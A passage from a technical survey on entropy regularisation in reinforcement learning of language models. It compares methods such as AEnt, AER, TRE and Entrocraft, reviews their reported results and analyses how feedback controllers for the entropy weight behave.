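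|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems | 7,500 from MATH | 40,000 from OpenR1-Math | 6,144 from DeepMath |
| Share of tokens dropped | 33% | 25% | 33% |
| Entropy band (nats) | 0.15 to 0.24 | 0.35 to 0.62 | 0 to 0.30 |
| Starting weight | 0.002 | 0.0003 | 0.002 |
| Limits on the weight | 0.0006 to 0.009 | 0.00004 to 0.001 | 0.0006 to 0.005 |
| Weight change per nat outside the band | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
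| GRPO | 45.0 | 61.6 | 51.4 |
| With ordinary bonus | 45.2 | 62.5 | 51.5 |
| With AEnt | 46.8 | 64.4 | 54.2 |

The weight changes slowly under these settings. For the first model, if entropy stayed 0.1 nats below the band, the weight would rise by 0.0002 per step and reach its upper limit after 35 steps. Skywork's rule, by comparison, changes its coefficient by 0.005 in one step. AEnt also keeps the weight constant until the second or third pass through the training problems.

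Because the lower limit on the weight is above zero, AEnt still rewards entropy when the policy's entropy is above the band. For the 7B model, the band starts at zero and entropy can't be negative, so the weight could only stay the same or decrease from its starting value.

AEnt scored highest on five of the six benchmarks for each model. In one ablation, a constant weight on the clamped entropy gave about the same score as the band rule, but entropy rose sharply midway through the run and the responses became longer and repetitive. In another ablation, AEnt beat the baselines at several values of p. Shen suggests raising p until performance drops.

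The first ablation suggests that the clamp caused the improvement in accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with the code, because the least likely third of a vocabulary normally holds almost no probability and contributes almost nothing to the entropy or its gradient. Variation between training runs could explain part of the gain, and running the band rule several times without a clamp would show how much.

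AEnt took fewer GPU-hours than GRPO to reach GRPO's best score, 35 against 57 for the first model and 186 against 237 for the second. But each update took 7 to 9 percent more GPU time than with GRPO, partly because the responses were longer.

### One distribution under several measures

Suppose five plausible tokens have probabilities of 55, 25, 12, 5 and 2.9 percent, and the other 151,638 tokens share the remaining 0.1 percent equally. Now suppose this tail grows to 2 percent and the probabilities of the five plausible tokens shrink in proportion. If every position had a 2 percent tail, a 1,000-token response would contain about 20 junk tokens.

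| Entropy computed over | Tokens included | Nats with a 0.1% tail | Nats with a 2% tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full vocabulary | 151,643 | 1.201 | 1.495 |
| Clamped vocabulary, lowest 33% dropped | 101,601 | 1.195 | 1.393 |
| 99% nucleus, rescaled | 5, then about 75,800 | 1.182 | 1.340 |
| 90% nucleus, rescaled | 3 | 0.927 | 0.927 |
| Top two tokens, rescaled | 2 | 0.621 | 0.621 |
| Top 500 tokens, not rescaled | 500 | 1.182 | 1.180 |

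With the thin tail, the clamped entropy is within 0.006 nats of the full entropy. This calculation gives every token in the tail the same probability, which overstates the effect of the clamp. In a real model, the least likely third of the vocabulary has much less than a third of the tail's probability, so the difference would be smaller.

The measures also have different scales. With a target of 1 nat, tuning would push entropy down under the first measure and up under the 90 percent nucleus, although the policy is the same. Selecting positions shifts the scale further. In the earlier example of a response with 1 nat at a fifth of its positions and none elsewhere, averaging over only the top fifth would give 1 nat instead of 0.2. A target such as Skywork's 0.2 therefore can't be copied to a restricted measure. SIREN avoids this problem by measuring its starting value with the same restrictions.

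### Useful tokens outside the set

A restricted bonus doesn't raise the logits of tokens outside its set. With a 90 percent nucleus, the bonus doesn't directly raise the fourth and fifth tokens in the example, although both are plausible. If the top token has 91 percent of the probability and a good alternative has 9 percent, the nucleus contains only the top token, so the entropy over the nucleus and the bonus's gradient are both zero. The bonus therefore disappears where the policy is close to collapsing onto a single token.

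*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) reports that ordinary GRPO suppresses rare tokens such as "wait", which can start a new line of reasoning. An ordinary entropy bonus didn't solve this, because it also made irrelevant tokens such as "cost" and "fine" more common, and training collapsed faster than it did without the bonus.

That paper's own method discards tokens below a probability threshold and protects the rest. It relies on useful rare tokens having a higher average probability than irrelevant ones, so it can still misjudge individual tokens. However, an absolute threshold can keep a useful alternative with 9 percent probability that a 90 percent nucleus would exclude.

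*TRE* tests how many tokens the set should include. It adds an entropy bonus to PPO, computed over either the K most probable tokens or a nucleus. It multiplies this entropy by ln|A| divided by the logarithm of the set's size, so that the maximum is the same for sets of any size. For two tokens the multiplier is 17, which turns a nominal weight of 0.001 into an effective weight of 0.017. The following accuracies are for Qwen2.5-Instruct models, with 5,000 test problems per task and eight responses per problem.

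| Task and model size | PPO | Ordinary bonus | Top two tokens | 99% nucleus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 1.5B | 57.04 | 56.64 | 58.26 | 58.28 |
| Countdown, 1.5B | 64.12 | 63.20 | 66.28 | 66.96 |
| MATH, 7B | 73.52 | 73.66 | 74.29 | 74.27 |
| Countdown, 7B | 72.38 | 72.60 | 74.76 | 75.30 |

The gains are small but appear on both tasks and both models. On the 1.5B model, the top two tokens worked better than the top five or ten, and the 99 percent nucleus worked better than the 90 or 99.9 percent nucleus. On Countdown, widening the nucleus to 99.9 percent lowered accuracy from 66.96 to 65.7. The 90 percent nucleus often did worse than the top two tokens, which fits the concern that a narrow nucleus excludes useful alternatives.

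Counting a fixed number of tokens can encourage errors, because a two-token bonus still pushes up the probability of the second most probable token when only one token is valid. On Countdown, the average probability of the top token fell to about 0.67 midway through training with the two-token bonus. With the nucleus, that probability soon recovered from an early fluctuation and settled near 0.9. A 99 percent nucleus turns the bonus off wherever the top token has a probability of at least 99 percent, because the nucleus then contains only that token.

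Anyone implementing *TRE* should follow its equations and not its pseudocode. The pseudocode omits a minus sign, so minimising its loss would lower entropy.

### The set changes with the policy

*TRE* describes its set as the tokens that are plausible under the pretrained model, and SIREN has a similar motivation. But both compute the nucleus from the model being trained, as AEnt does for its clamp, so each update can change which tokens the next update encourages.

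In the example, the 99 percent nucleus contains only the five plausible tokens while the tail has 0.1 percent of the probability. When the tail reaches 2 percent, those five tokens have only 98 percent, so the nucleus must also include about 75,800 junk tokens to reach 99 percent. From then on, the bonus directly encourages those junk tokens.

The bonus can help cause this. It evens out the plausible tokens by lowering the top token's logit and raising those of less likely tokens in the set. The top token loses more probability than the others gain, and part of the difference goes to the tail, even though its logits haven't changed. Suppose each logit could move independently and only the bonus acted. Evening out the five tokens completely would raise the tail from 0.1 to 0.17 percent, which is still harmless. If the tail started at 0.7 percent, the same process would raise it to 1.17 percent,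 and the nucleus would then take in about 22,000 junk tokens.

In real training, the rewards counteract this process and shared network weights complicate it. Still, an expanding nucleus plausibly explains why SIREN's restrictions failed without the squared penalty. A set with a fixed number of tokens can't expand, though the tokens in it can change.

One could instead choose the set with a frozen copy of the starting model, so that junk tokens could not enter it during training. This would require running a second model on every response. It would also exclude useful tokens that had low probability under the starting model, even after training had made them likely.

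### A tail that restricted entropy misses

A narrow set has the opposite problem, because the tail can grow without affecting the measurement. *AdaKP* (2026) uses an exact decomposition that separates the two parts. If the tokens outside the set have a total probability of ε, then

H = H₂(ε) + (1 − ε) H_set + ε H_tail

Here H_set and H_tail are the entropies inside and outside the set after rescaling, and H₂(ε) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. A rescaled measure includes only H_set. If the set is the five plausible tokens in the example, H_set stays at 1.182 nats as the tail grows from 0.1 to 2 percent, while the full entropy rises by 0.29 nats.

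This can cause an automatic rule to adjust the bonus wrongly. Suppose the top token has 97 percent of the probability at every position and the other 3 percent is spread evenly over junk tokens. The full entropy is 0.49 nats, well above a target of 0.2, but a 90 percent nucleus contains only the top token and has an entropy of 0. A rule that used the nucleus entropy would keep raising the weight of the bonus, even though the text already contains an average of 30 junk tokens per 1,000.

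Benchmark scores may not reveal probability leaking into the tail either. *TRE* samples its test responses from a 70 percent nucleus, which excludes the tail, so leaked probability could lower the scores only through its effect on training. A small drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that little leaked. Shen samples test responses from the 20 most probable tokens at a temperature of 0.6. SIREN also tests at 0.6, which makes rare tokens much rarer. All three papers sample at a temperature of 1 during training, when junk tokens can still appear.

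It is safer to apply the entropy bonus to a restricted set of tokens and also record the total probability outside that set. This adds one number per position and would show the growing tail in both examples.

### The cost of exact entropy and top-K estimates

Keeping only the 500 largest logits at each position would reduce the memory for a response of 32,768 tokens from about 10 gigabytes to 33 megabytes. The software would still have to compute all the logits once to find the largest and convert them to probabilities, but it could do so in pieces. AEnt's clamp also requires ranking the vocabulary, which Ant Group does on the CPU to save GPU memory.

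*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares top-K estimates with exact values in supervised training. With K = 20, the correlation was 0.999, and the estimate needed almost no extra memory. This supports using the estimate to find uncertain positions in a model with a thin tail, but it doesn't show that the estimate stays accurate as the tail grows. In the last row of the earlier table, the top-500 estimate falls slightly while the true entropy rises by a quarter.

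*Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) bounds the entropy that such an estimate misses by assuming that the unseen probability is spread evenly. If N tokens are unseen and their total probability is Q, the missing amount is at most

Q ln(N/Q)

An estimate that counts only the top 500 tokens of a Qwen vocabulary can miss at most 0.019 nats when the other tokens' total probability, Q, is 0.1 percent, and at most 0.19 nats when Q is 1.15 percent, which is nearly all of a 0.2-nat target. The bound is much smaller if the software samples from only the 50 most probable tokens, as in that paper's example, because the rest can't be chosen.

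The software that generates training responses often already returns the top-K probabilities and the total probability Q of the remaining tokens. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) uses these to estimate how an update will change the divergence between two policies. It treats the remaining tokens either as one combined token or as equally likely. For entropy, the first choice gives a lower limit and the second an upper limit. When Q is 1.15 percent, the remaining tokens contribute between 0.05 and 0.19 nats. That range is too wide for precise control around 0.2 nats, but Q is known exactly and can be used to trigger a warning.

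In *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO*, Chawla, Salvi and Baidya (2026) use the entropy of the top 500 tokens to weight updates rather than as a reward. In responses with below-average rewards, they reduce the weight of each token's update according to the total entropy up to that point, reasoning that updates after uncertain choices are less reliable. A small error in the entropy estimate changes only the size of an update, whereas an error in a target-entropy rule can change the policy in the wrong direction.

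Chawla and colleagues tried only K = 500 and used one random seed, so their training runs provide little evidence about the choice of K, even for their own purpose. On a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, the entropy estimate fell from 0.35 to 0.11 nats over 180 steps. Final accuracy on GSM8K was 84.6 percent, the same as with ordinary GRPO.

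## Taking the target from the model and changing it during training

Skywork uses the same target, 0.2 nats, for every model. But Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy Regularization*, found that entropy at the start of training varies widely with the base model, the training problems and the sampling temperature, so they set the target as a fraction of the starting entropy. Other work sets a curve for entropy to follow during training.

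### An absolute target and a relative one

Suppose model A has a starting entropy of 0.3 nats and model B has 1.0. The table compares an absolute target of 0.2 nats with a relative target of 0.4 times the starting entropy, the default of Zhang and colleagues.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting entropy (perplexity) | 0.30 (1.35) | 1.00 (2.72) |
| Absolute target (perplexity) | 0.20 (1.22) | 0.20 (1.22) |
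| Share of starting entropy left at the absolute target | 67% | 20% |
| Relative target (perplexity) | 0.12 (1.13) | 0.40 (1.49) |
| Share of starting entropy left at the relative target | 40% | 40% |

Under the absolute target, model A can lose only a third of its entropy before the bonus switches on, while model B can lose four fifths. A third model that started at 0.15 nats would receive the bonus from the beginning, which would push its entropy above its starting value.

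A relative target also adapts to how the software measures entropy. If the software computes entropy over only a nucleus of tokens, or divides the logits by the sampling temperature first, the starting value and the target change together, as they do with SIREN's anchor.

However, starting entropy also includes probability spread over useless tokens. Suppose both models have 0.3 nats of entropy among sensible tokens, but model B also spreads about 4.5 percent of its probability evenly over the rest of a Qwen vocabulary, which raises its total entropy to 1.0 nats. Setting the target as a fraction of starting entropy then gives B more than three times A's target, although B has no more good alternatives than A. If training removes the probability on useless tokens, B can meet its target of 0.4 nats only by becoming less certain among the sensible tokens than it was at the start.

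### Adaptive Entropy Regularization

Zhang and colleagues call their method Adaptive Entropy Regularization (AER). It adds an entropy term to GRPO and works as follows:

1. In the first training step, measure the policy's average token entropy, H₀, and set the target to H_target = τH₀.
2. For each question q, compute g(q), the share of its sampled responses that are correct, and give the question an entropy weight of λ(q) = α · max(0, ρ − g(q))/ρ.
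3. Update the policy on the GRPO objective plus λ(q) times the average token entropy of the responses to q.
4. Change the global coefficient: α ← max(0, α + η · sign(H_target − H)), where H is the current entropy. Return to step 2 with new questions.

The defaults are τ = 0.4, ρ = 0.2 and η = 0.005. Step 4 uses the same fixed step as Skywork's rule and includes the floor at zero that Skywork's printed formula lacks. It has no gate, so when entropy rises above the target, α stays in effect while it gradually shrinks. From 0.05, α would take ten steps to reach zero.

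With eight responses per question, a question with no correct responses gets the full weight α, one with a single correct response gets 0.375α, and all others get zero. Zhang and colleagues justify this weighting with an experiment in which they trained Qwen3-4B-Base separately on easy problems (GSM8K) and hard ones (AIME and AMC), using several constant weights. A stronger bonus raised accuracy on the hard problems and lowered it on the easy ones. At a weight of 0.1, accuracy suddenly dropped on both.

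The bonus is therefore strongest on questions where every response is wrong. These runs had no KL penalty, so no other term has a gradient there. Skywork drops such groups of responses. A model may fail a question because it writes junk, and then receive the full bonus for more randomness. The only protection is step 4, which reduces α once entropy, averaged over all questions, exceeds the target.

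### AER's results

Zhang and colleagues trained two models with four gradient steps per batch, more than Skywork recommends for its own rule. The table gives averages over four mathematics benchmarks. Clip-Cov, the strongest competing method, blocks the updates from a few of the tokens that lower entropy most.

| Method | 4B accuracy | 4B, solved in 32 attempts | 8B accuracy | 8B, solved in 32 attempts |
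|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 24.8 | 61.5 | 33.1 | 66.6 |
| GRPO | 43.9 | 64.0 | 46.0 | 66.0 |
| With clip-higher | 45.3 | 63.9 | 51.3 | 74.5 |
| With Clip-Cov | 50.1 | 70.6 | 55.0 | 75.2 |
| With AER | 51.1 | 72.5 | 55.4 | 76.0 |

AER scores far higher than plain GRPO but only 0.4 to 1.9 points higher than Clip-Cov, which has no entropy target. Its advantage over GRPO grows with more attempts per problem. On AIME 2025, the 8B model solved 62.8 percent of problems at least once in 256 attempts after AER, compared with 47.1 percent after GRPO and 50.3 percent before any reinforcement learning. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 33.0 percent accuracy on AIME 2024 with AER, compared with 25.7 percent with GRPO.

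Removing parts of the method from the 8B run gave these average accuracies:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.0 |
| Tuned constant weight | 48.8 |
| Difficulty weighting only | 53.7 |
| Anchored target and adjustable α only | 53.5 |
| Full method | 55.4 |

Difficulty weighting alone, with no target entropy, came within two points of the full method. The fourth row is harder to interpret because its scores on all four benchmarks are identical to those for ρ = 1 in another experiment. At ρ = 1, λ(q) is α(1 − g(q)), so a question's weight still depends on its difficulty. If both sets of scores came from the same run, the paper contains no test of the anchored target with equal weights for all questions.

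The average stayed between 55.1 and 55.8 as ρ varied from 0 to 0.8. It was highest at ρ = 0, where a separate term in the formula gives the bonus only to questions with no correct response. Rewarding entropy where GRPO has no gradient therefore did no visible harm in these runs.

### How firmly the evidence supports a fraction of 0.4

To argue for a target below the starting entropy, Zhang and colleagues cite an empirical formula for accuracy, R = −a exp(H) + b, fitted to runs without entropy control. With a positive a, the formula predicts the highest accuracy at zero entropy, so it can't identify a best level in between. The evidence has to come from their experiment with eight values of τ on Qwen3-8B-Base:

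| τ | Average of four benchmarks | Average without AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 54.3 | 64.5 |
| 0.3 | 54.2 | 64.6 |
| 0.4 | 55.4 | 65.5 |
| 0.5 | 54.8 | 65.1 |
| 0.6 | 54.9 | 65.5 |
| 0.8 | 54.9 | 65.2 |
| 1.0 | 54.1 | 64.4 |
| 1.2 | 53.1 | 63.9 |

They recommend 0.4 to 0.6, but every value from 0.2 to 1.0 scored within 1.3 points of the best and at least 8 points above GRPO. They also chose each run's checkpoint by its accuracy on AIME 2025, one of the four test sets. Without AIME 2025, 0.4 and 0.6 are tied and 0.8 is close behind. The results are good evidence against setting the target above the starting entropy, but only weak evidence for any particular fraction below it.

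An independent comparison found a smaller benefit. *PAEC* ran AER with its default settings on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and chose checkpoints on AIME 2023, which was not a test set. AER's accuracy averaged 32.7 over five benchmarks, compared with 30.3 for GRPO. (The paper prints 32.4, but its five scores average 32.7.) Two thirds of the gain came from AIME 2025, and AER scored lower than GRPO on MATH-500, at 66.6 compared with 68.5.

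*PAEC*'s own method also uses an anchor, averaged over the first four training steps. AER measures its anchor in a single step, so an unrepresentative first batch would shift the target for the whole run. Averaging over many steps would set the anchor too low, because entropy would already have begun to fall. When entropy drops below a floor, set at a fraction of the anchor, *PAEC* adds a squared penalty to a constant entropy bonus of 0.0008. At 0.1 nats below the floor, the penalty doubles the bonus's effective weight. Removing the penalty lowered average accuracy from 32.7 to 31.2.

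### Prescribing a curve

A constant target sets the same entropy level for the beginning and end of training. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* argues that the path of entropy during training predicts performance better than its final value, because runs that differed only in the last steps performed about equally well. The paper also reports that checkpoints with more cumulative entropy were more accurate. This correlation is weaker evidence, because cumulative entropy can only grow during training, and accuracy usually rises too.

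Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, let the user prescribe the path. Their method, Entrocraft, takes a lower and an upper entropy limit for each stage of training and has no entropy term. It controls entropy by choosing which responses the policy learns from:

- Below the lower limit, it drops the responses with positive advantages.
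- Above the upper limit, it drops those with negative advantages.
- Between the limits, it keeps every response.

This works because raising the probability of an already likely response concentrates the distribution, while lowering it spreads the probability out. Negative updates are also more selective than an entropy bonus, because they raise the logit of a sensible alternative far more than that of any single junk token.

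Li and colleagues compared three schedules for the entropy target on Qwen3-4B-Base over 400,000 training samples. One held the target at 0.5 nats. The other two lowered the entropy limits from 0.6 and 0.7 nats to 0.1 and 0.2, one linearly and the other along a cosine. With the constant target, entropy began to fluctuate sharply after about 200,000 samples and performance fell. With both decaying schedules, the model kept improving until the end of training, and the linear one did slightly better.

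They attribute the instability to a shortage of wrong answers. If seven of eight responses are correct and entropy is too low, Entrocraft trains only on the wrong response, which has an advantage of −2.65, compared with +0.38 for each correct one. As the model improves, the steps that raise entropy rely on fewer samples. A falling target needs fewer of these steps.

The comparison doesn't separate the effect of changing the target over time from the effect of its level. If the linear decay covers the whole run, the midpoint between its limits falls to 0.4 nats after 200,000 samples and to 0.15 by the end. A constant target of 0.2 or 0.3 might also have been stable, but the main comparison didn't include one. In a further test, Li and colleagues found that overly high constant targets made training unstable, which suggests that the level matters. On Atari, Xu and colleagues' schedule was not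 clearly better than a constant target of half the maximum.

The next table shows accuracy on MATH-500, then on AIME 2025, during the long run with linear decay.

| Training samples | GRPO | With clip-higher | With Clip-Cov | With Entrocraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 75.2, 9.9 | 76.0, 9.6 | 76.5, 10.9 | 76.9, 13.1 |
| 200,000 | 75.4, 10.1 | 77.6, 12.3 | 78.1, 12.5 | 78.9, 14.2 |
| 300,000 | 75.6, 9.6 | 78.4, 12.8 | 79.7, 14.2 | 79.3, 14.8 |
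| 400,000 | 76.6, 9.4 | 78.8, 13.6 | 77.5, 15.0 | 79.9, 16.2 |

GRPO barely improved after the first 100,000 samples, while Entrocraft gained three points on each benchmark. Clip-Cov was ahead of Entrocraft on MATH-500 at 300,000 samples, although Li and colleagues write that Entrocraft beat every rival at every stage.

A separate Entrocraft run on 100,000 samples reached 79.0 on MATH-500 and 16.5 on AIME 2025, well above the long run's scores after the same number of samples. This may be because the short run had finished its entropy decay, while the long run's entropy was still around 0.5 nats. If so, a user has to fit the entropy curve to the planned length of training, as with a learning-rate schedule, and stopping early would lower accuracy.

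The limits are absolute values in nats, so they may suit some models better than others. Entrocraft raised average accuracy over three benchmarks by 6.3 points for Qwen3-4B-Base, but by only 1.9 for the 8B version and 1.2 for the 14B. The 8B model finished at 51.9, below the 4B model's 53.5. Each setting has only one score, so these differences could also reflect variation between runs.

### Curves that rise before they fall

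Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, compared three other entropy curves, produced by changing GRPO's clipping limits during training. The first raises entropy and then lowers it. The second lets entropy fall, raises it before it collapses, and then lowers it again. Both follow a fixed schedule.

The third changes the clipping limits to raise entropy when measured entropy drops to 0.2 times its starting value, and to lower it when entropy passes an upper threshold. That threshold falls steadily from the starting entropy to 0.2 times that value, so the oscillations in entropy shrink. The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

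| Curve | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Phi-4-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without control | 51.4 | 46.7 | 52.6 |
| Rise, then fall | 56.1 | 47.4 | 56.4 |
| Fall, rise, then fall | 53.9 | 47.9 | 55.3 |
| Shrinking oscillations | 55.1 | 48.4 | 53.9 |

All three curves beat GRPO on all three models, but their ranking varies by model. Chen and colleagues recommend the first curve for models already given supervised fine-tuning and the second for base or high-entropy models. This advice is a reasonable hypothesis, but it is based on the same runs. On Qwen2.5-7B, the oscillating curve had a slightly higher average than the one they recommend for base models.

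They also tried using the first curve for 30, 40, 50 or 60 percent of the run, and 50 percent worked best. With 60 percent, entropy rose higher but then fell too fast.

### Dividing by the logarithm of the vocabulary size

Some image generators also write one token at a time, with each token standing for part of the image. Baran, Kandemir and Cinbis (2026), in *Policy-based Tuning of Autoregressive Image Models with Instance- and Distribution-Level Rewards*, trained such models with GRPO. Their token vocabulary has K = 16,384 entries, and they divide the average token entropy by ln K, or 9.70 nats, to get a fraction h between 0 and 1. The entropy weight is

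c = c_sched · exp(3(h_target − h))

Here c_sched is a planned weight that rises to 0.0022 early in training, stays there, and decays near the end. The program leaves c_sched unchanged if h is within 0.015 of the target, and keeps c between 0.00007 and 0.004. The target is 10 percent above the pretrained model's entropy, so the rule pushes the model to become more random, and entropy did rise during training. A higher target makes sense for images because the goal is variety as well as quality.

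Dividing by ln K, where K is the vocabulary size, does not make entropy targets comparable across vocabularies. A fraction f of the maximum entropy corresponds to a perplexity of K^f, so using the same f for every vocabulary assumes that the number of good choices grows as K^f.

| Vocabulary | Size | Perplexity at 10% of the maximum | Fraction that gives three effective choices |
|---|---|---|---|
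| Atari game | 9 | 1.25 | 50% |
| Image tokens | 16,384 | 2.64 | 11% |
| Qwen tokens | 151,643 | 3.30 | 9% |

The two large vocabularies differ in ln K by only 23 percent, far less than the difference between starting entropies of 0.3 and 1.0 nats. Baran and colleagues used the same vocabulary size in every experiment. They divide both the measured entropy and its anchor by ln K, so ln K has no effect on the target entropy and changes only the units of the other settings.

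Those units would cause trouble if someone applied the rule unchanged to text. With a Qwen vocabulary, the tolerance of 0.015 equals 0.18 nats, and a target of 0.2 nats equals 0.017 in the rule's units. If entropy then collapsed to zero, the gap would barely exceed the tolerance, and the weight would rise by only about 5 percent.

The experiments on images only modestly support the feedback. On a mid-sized model, Baran and colleagues compared the adjustable weight with a constant and a scheduled weight of 0.002. The adjustable version came closest to the statistics of real images and covered more of their variety (recall of 0.63 against 0.61), but had a lower Inception Score, which measures how recognisable and varied the images are (216 against about 226). Its weight could also rise to 0.004, twice that of the alternatives, so the difference may come from a stronger bonus rather than the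 feedback.

*PAEC* instead divides the entropy at each position by the logarithm of the number of tokens in the nucleus, because a larger nucleus permits more entropy. It uses the result to decide which positions receive a bonus. This removes the dependence on unused vocabulary, but a position with its probability split evenly between two tokens gets the same score as one with it split evenly among ten. *PAEC* therefore keeps its entropy floor in nats.

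### What the starting value cannot determine

The user still has to choose what multiple of the anchor to use as the target. AER uses 0.4, SIREN uses 1, and the image models use 1.1. In the independent test of Skywork's rule, a target equal to the starting entropy did better on mathematics than a target of 0.2 nats, even though 0.2 nats was 55 percent of the starting entropy, which is within the range Zhang and colleagues recommend.

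It is also unclear whether relative targets transfer better than absolute ones. On a single model, trying several fractions is the same as trying several absolute values. A proper test would require finding the best target for at least two models with very different starting entropies, then checking whether the fractions agree more closely than the values in nats. Zhang and colleagues varied τ on only one model. They also used AER with unchanged settings on a second dataset and on Qwen2.5-7B, where it still outperformed clip-higher, but they did not compare it with an absolute target.

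Their results suggest that the choice may matter less than the opening example implies. If any fraction from 0.2 to 1.0 works about equally well, model A could use a target between 0.06 and 0.3 nats and model B one between 0.2 and 1.0. An absolute target of 0.2 would then be acceptable for both, though it is at the bottom of model B's range.

When training happens in stages, measuring a new anchor at the start of each stage lowers the target each time. If a model starts at 1.0 nats and finishes the first stage at its target of 0.4, the next target will be 0.16 nats, and the one after that 0.064. The user can avoid this by saving the original anchor. If later stages use different problems, the original model's entropy on those problems is a better anchor, and measuring it takes one batch of responses from that model.

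## Why the feedback loop becomes unstable, and other ways to hold entropy

Automatic temperature tuning is a feedback loop with a delay. The software measures entropy and adjusts α, but the adjustment changes entropy only through later policy updates. This makes it easy to adjust α too far, just as it is easy to turn a shower tap too far when a long pipe delays the hot water.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) studied a loop of the same form in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. Their simulated robots had to collect reward while keeping a cost, such as contact with hazards, below a limit. The usual method weights the cost by a multiplier, which it raises in proportion to how far the cost exceeds the limit. The multiplier is then a running sum of past errors. Engineers call this integral control. The dual update for α has the same structure, with the entropy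 gap as the error.

### A run that overshoots and one that settles

Suppose the reward lowers entropy by 0.02 nats at each step and the bonus raises it by 2α nats, so an α of 0.01 would hold entropy steady. Training starts at the target entropy of 0.2 nats, with α at zero. Under integral control, the software adds 0.05 times the gap (the target minus current entropy) to α at each step and never lets α go below zero. The last two columns show a run with an added proportional term, where α is the running sum plus 0.3 times the current gap.

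| Step | Entropy, integral only | α | Entropy, with proportional term | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.162 | 0.003 | 0.174 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.136 | 0.012 | 0.180 | 0.012 |
| 8 | 0.164 | 0.019 | 0.189 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.202 | 0.020 | 0.193 | 0.011 |
| 12 | 0.240 | 0.017 | 0.195 | 0.010 |
| 15 | 0.264 | 0.008 | 0.198 | 0.010 |
| 18 | 0.234 | 0.001 | 0.199 | 0.010 |
| 20 | 0.196 | 0.000 | 0.199 | 0.010 |

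With integral control alone, entropy returns to the target by step 10, but α is then twice the value needed to hold it there. α starts to shrink only after entropy has passed the target, so entropy keeps rising until step 15, and the cycle repeats about every 20 steps. α peaks a quarter of a cycle after entropy reaches its lowest point. Stooke and colleagues saw the same quarter-cycle lag between the multiplier and the cost in their robots.

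The proportional term acts at once and fades as entropy nears the target, which damps the oscillation. On its own, it would let entropy settle 0.033 nats below the target, because the term is zero at the target and something has to balance the reward's downward pressure on entropy.

In the robot experiments, raising the gain of the integral term made the oscillations smaller and faster, but at a very high gain the multiplier jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward. Adding a proportional term removed most of the oscillation and kept rewards fairly high over a wide range of integral gains. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) gives the same explanation for this benefit and warns that positive momentum in the multiplier's update makes overshoot more likely, while negative momentum damps it. Adam, the usual optimiser for α,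 has positive momentum by default.

Stooke and colleagues also tried a derivative term, which responds to how fast the cost is changing and can prevent overshoot. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates the disturbance itself and includes the other versions as special cases. Nobody has shown that language-model training needs controllers this complex.

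The gains depend on the scale of the rewards, even though the target entropy does not. Stooke and colleagues point out that if all rewards grow tenfold, the starting multiplier and every gain must also grow tenfold to produce the same learning curve. Soft actor-critic largely avoids this problem when it updates log α, because each step then changes α by a percentage of its current value.

### How much gain the loop tolerates

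The strength of the loop is the size of the correction multiplied by how much the policy responds to it. In the example, the proportional term removes 2 × 0.3, or 60 percent, of the gap at each step. With this term alone, a strength of 100 percent would close the gap in one step. Above 200 percent, each correction would overshoot by more than the gap it was correcting, so the swings would grow.

Delay lowers that limit from 200 to 100 percent if the entropy measurement is one step old, and to 45 percent if it is three steps old. In the example, a one-step delay would raise the peak under integral control from 0.264 to 0.333 nats. With the proportional term, the peak would be only 0.205 nats.

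Another difficulty with language models is that entropy's sensitivity to α changes during training. Near the value of α at which junk tokens begin to dominate, a 1 percent change in α can move the optimal policy's entropy by a third of a nat. Feedback gains that work early in a run may therefore be far too high later.

### Off-policy steps, noise and mismatched temperatures

Taking four gradient steps between entropy measurements, as in Skywork's unstable run, makes the loop roughly four times as strong. Reusing responses also pushes entropy down harder. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, GRPO lost nearly 90 percent of its entropy during training, while RLOO, a strictly on-policy method, lost considerably less. Asynchronous training also adds delay if the software measures entropy on responses from an older policy.

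Measured entropy is noisy because each batch contains different prompts. If average entropy varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats, the mean over a batch of 64 prompts has a standard error of about 0.013 nats. This noise hardly affects a proportional term with a small gain, but it matters more for a rule like Skywork's, which switches the whole bonus on or off at the target. Averaging the last ten measurements would reduce the noise but add a lag of four or five steps.

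A mismatch between sampling and training temperature biases the entropy measurement. In the earlier example of two tokens at 80 and 20 percent, sampling at a temperature of 0.6 lowers entropy from 0.50 nats to 0.30. Suppose a user sets the target to 0.30, but the training code computes entropy from the logits without dividing them by the temperature. The loop then lowers the model's own entropy to 0.30, which reduces the entropy of the sampling distribution to 0.10.

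The mismatch can also distort the updates. If the code compares training probabilities at a temperature of 1 with sampling probabilities at 0.6, the rarer token has a ratio of 0.20/0.09, or 2.2, before training has changed anything. In correct responses, an upper clipping limit of 1.2 removes the rarer token's gradient, while the common token has a ratio of 0.88 and keeps its gradient, so entropy falls.

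*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* traces a subtler bias to number formats. Common training software rounds log-probabilities to bfloat16, a 16-bit format with few significant digits. The rounding raises the average probability ratio, so tokens that are gaining probability reach the upper clipping limit sooner and tokens that are losing it reach the lower limit later, both of which reduce entropy. When the researchers kept full precision for these values and trained in float16, a more precise 16-bit format, DAPO's entropy on one task rose rapidly instead of collapsing. Such errors are worth ruling out before tuning a controller, because fixing them later changes the effect on entropy that the controller has to counteract.

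### Wind-up

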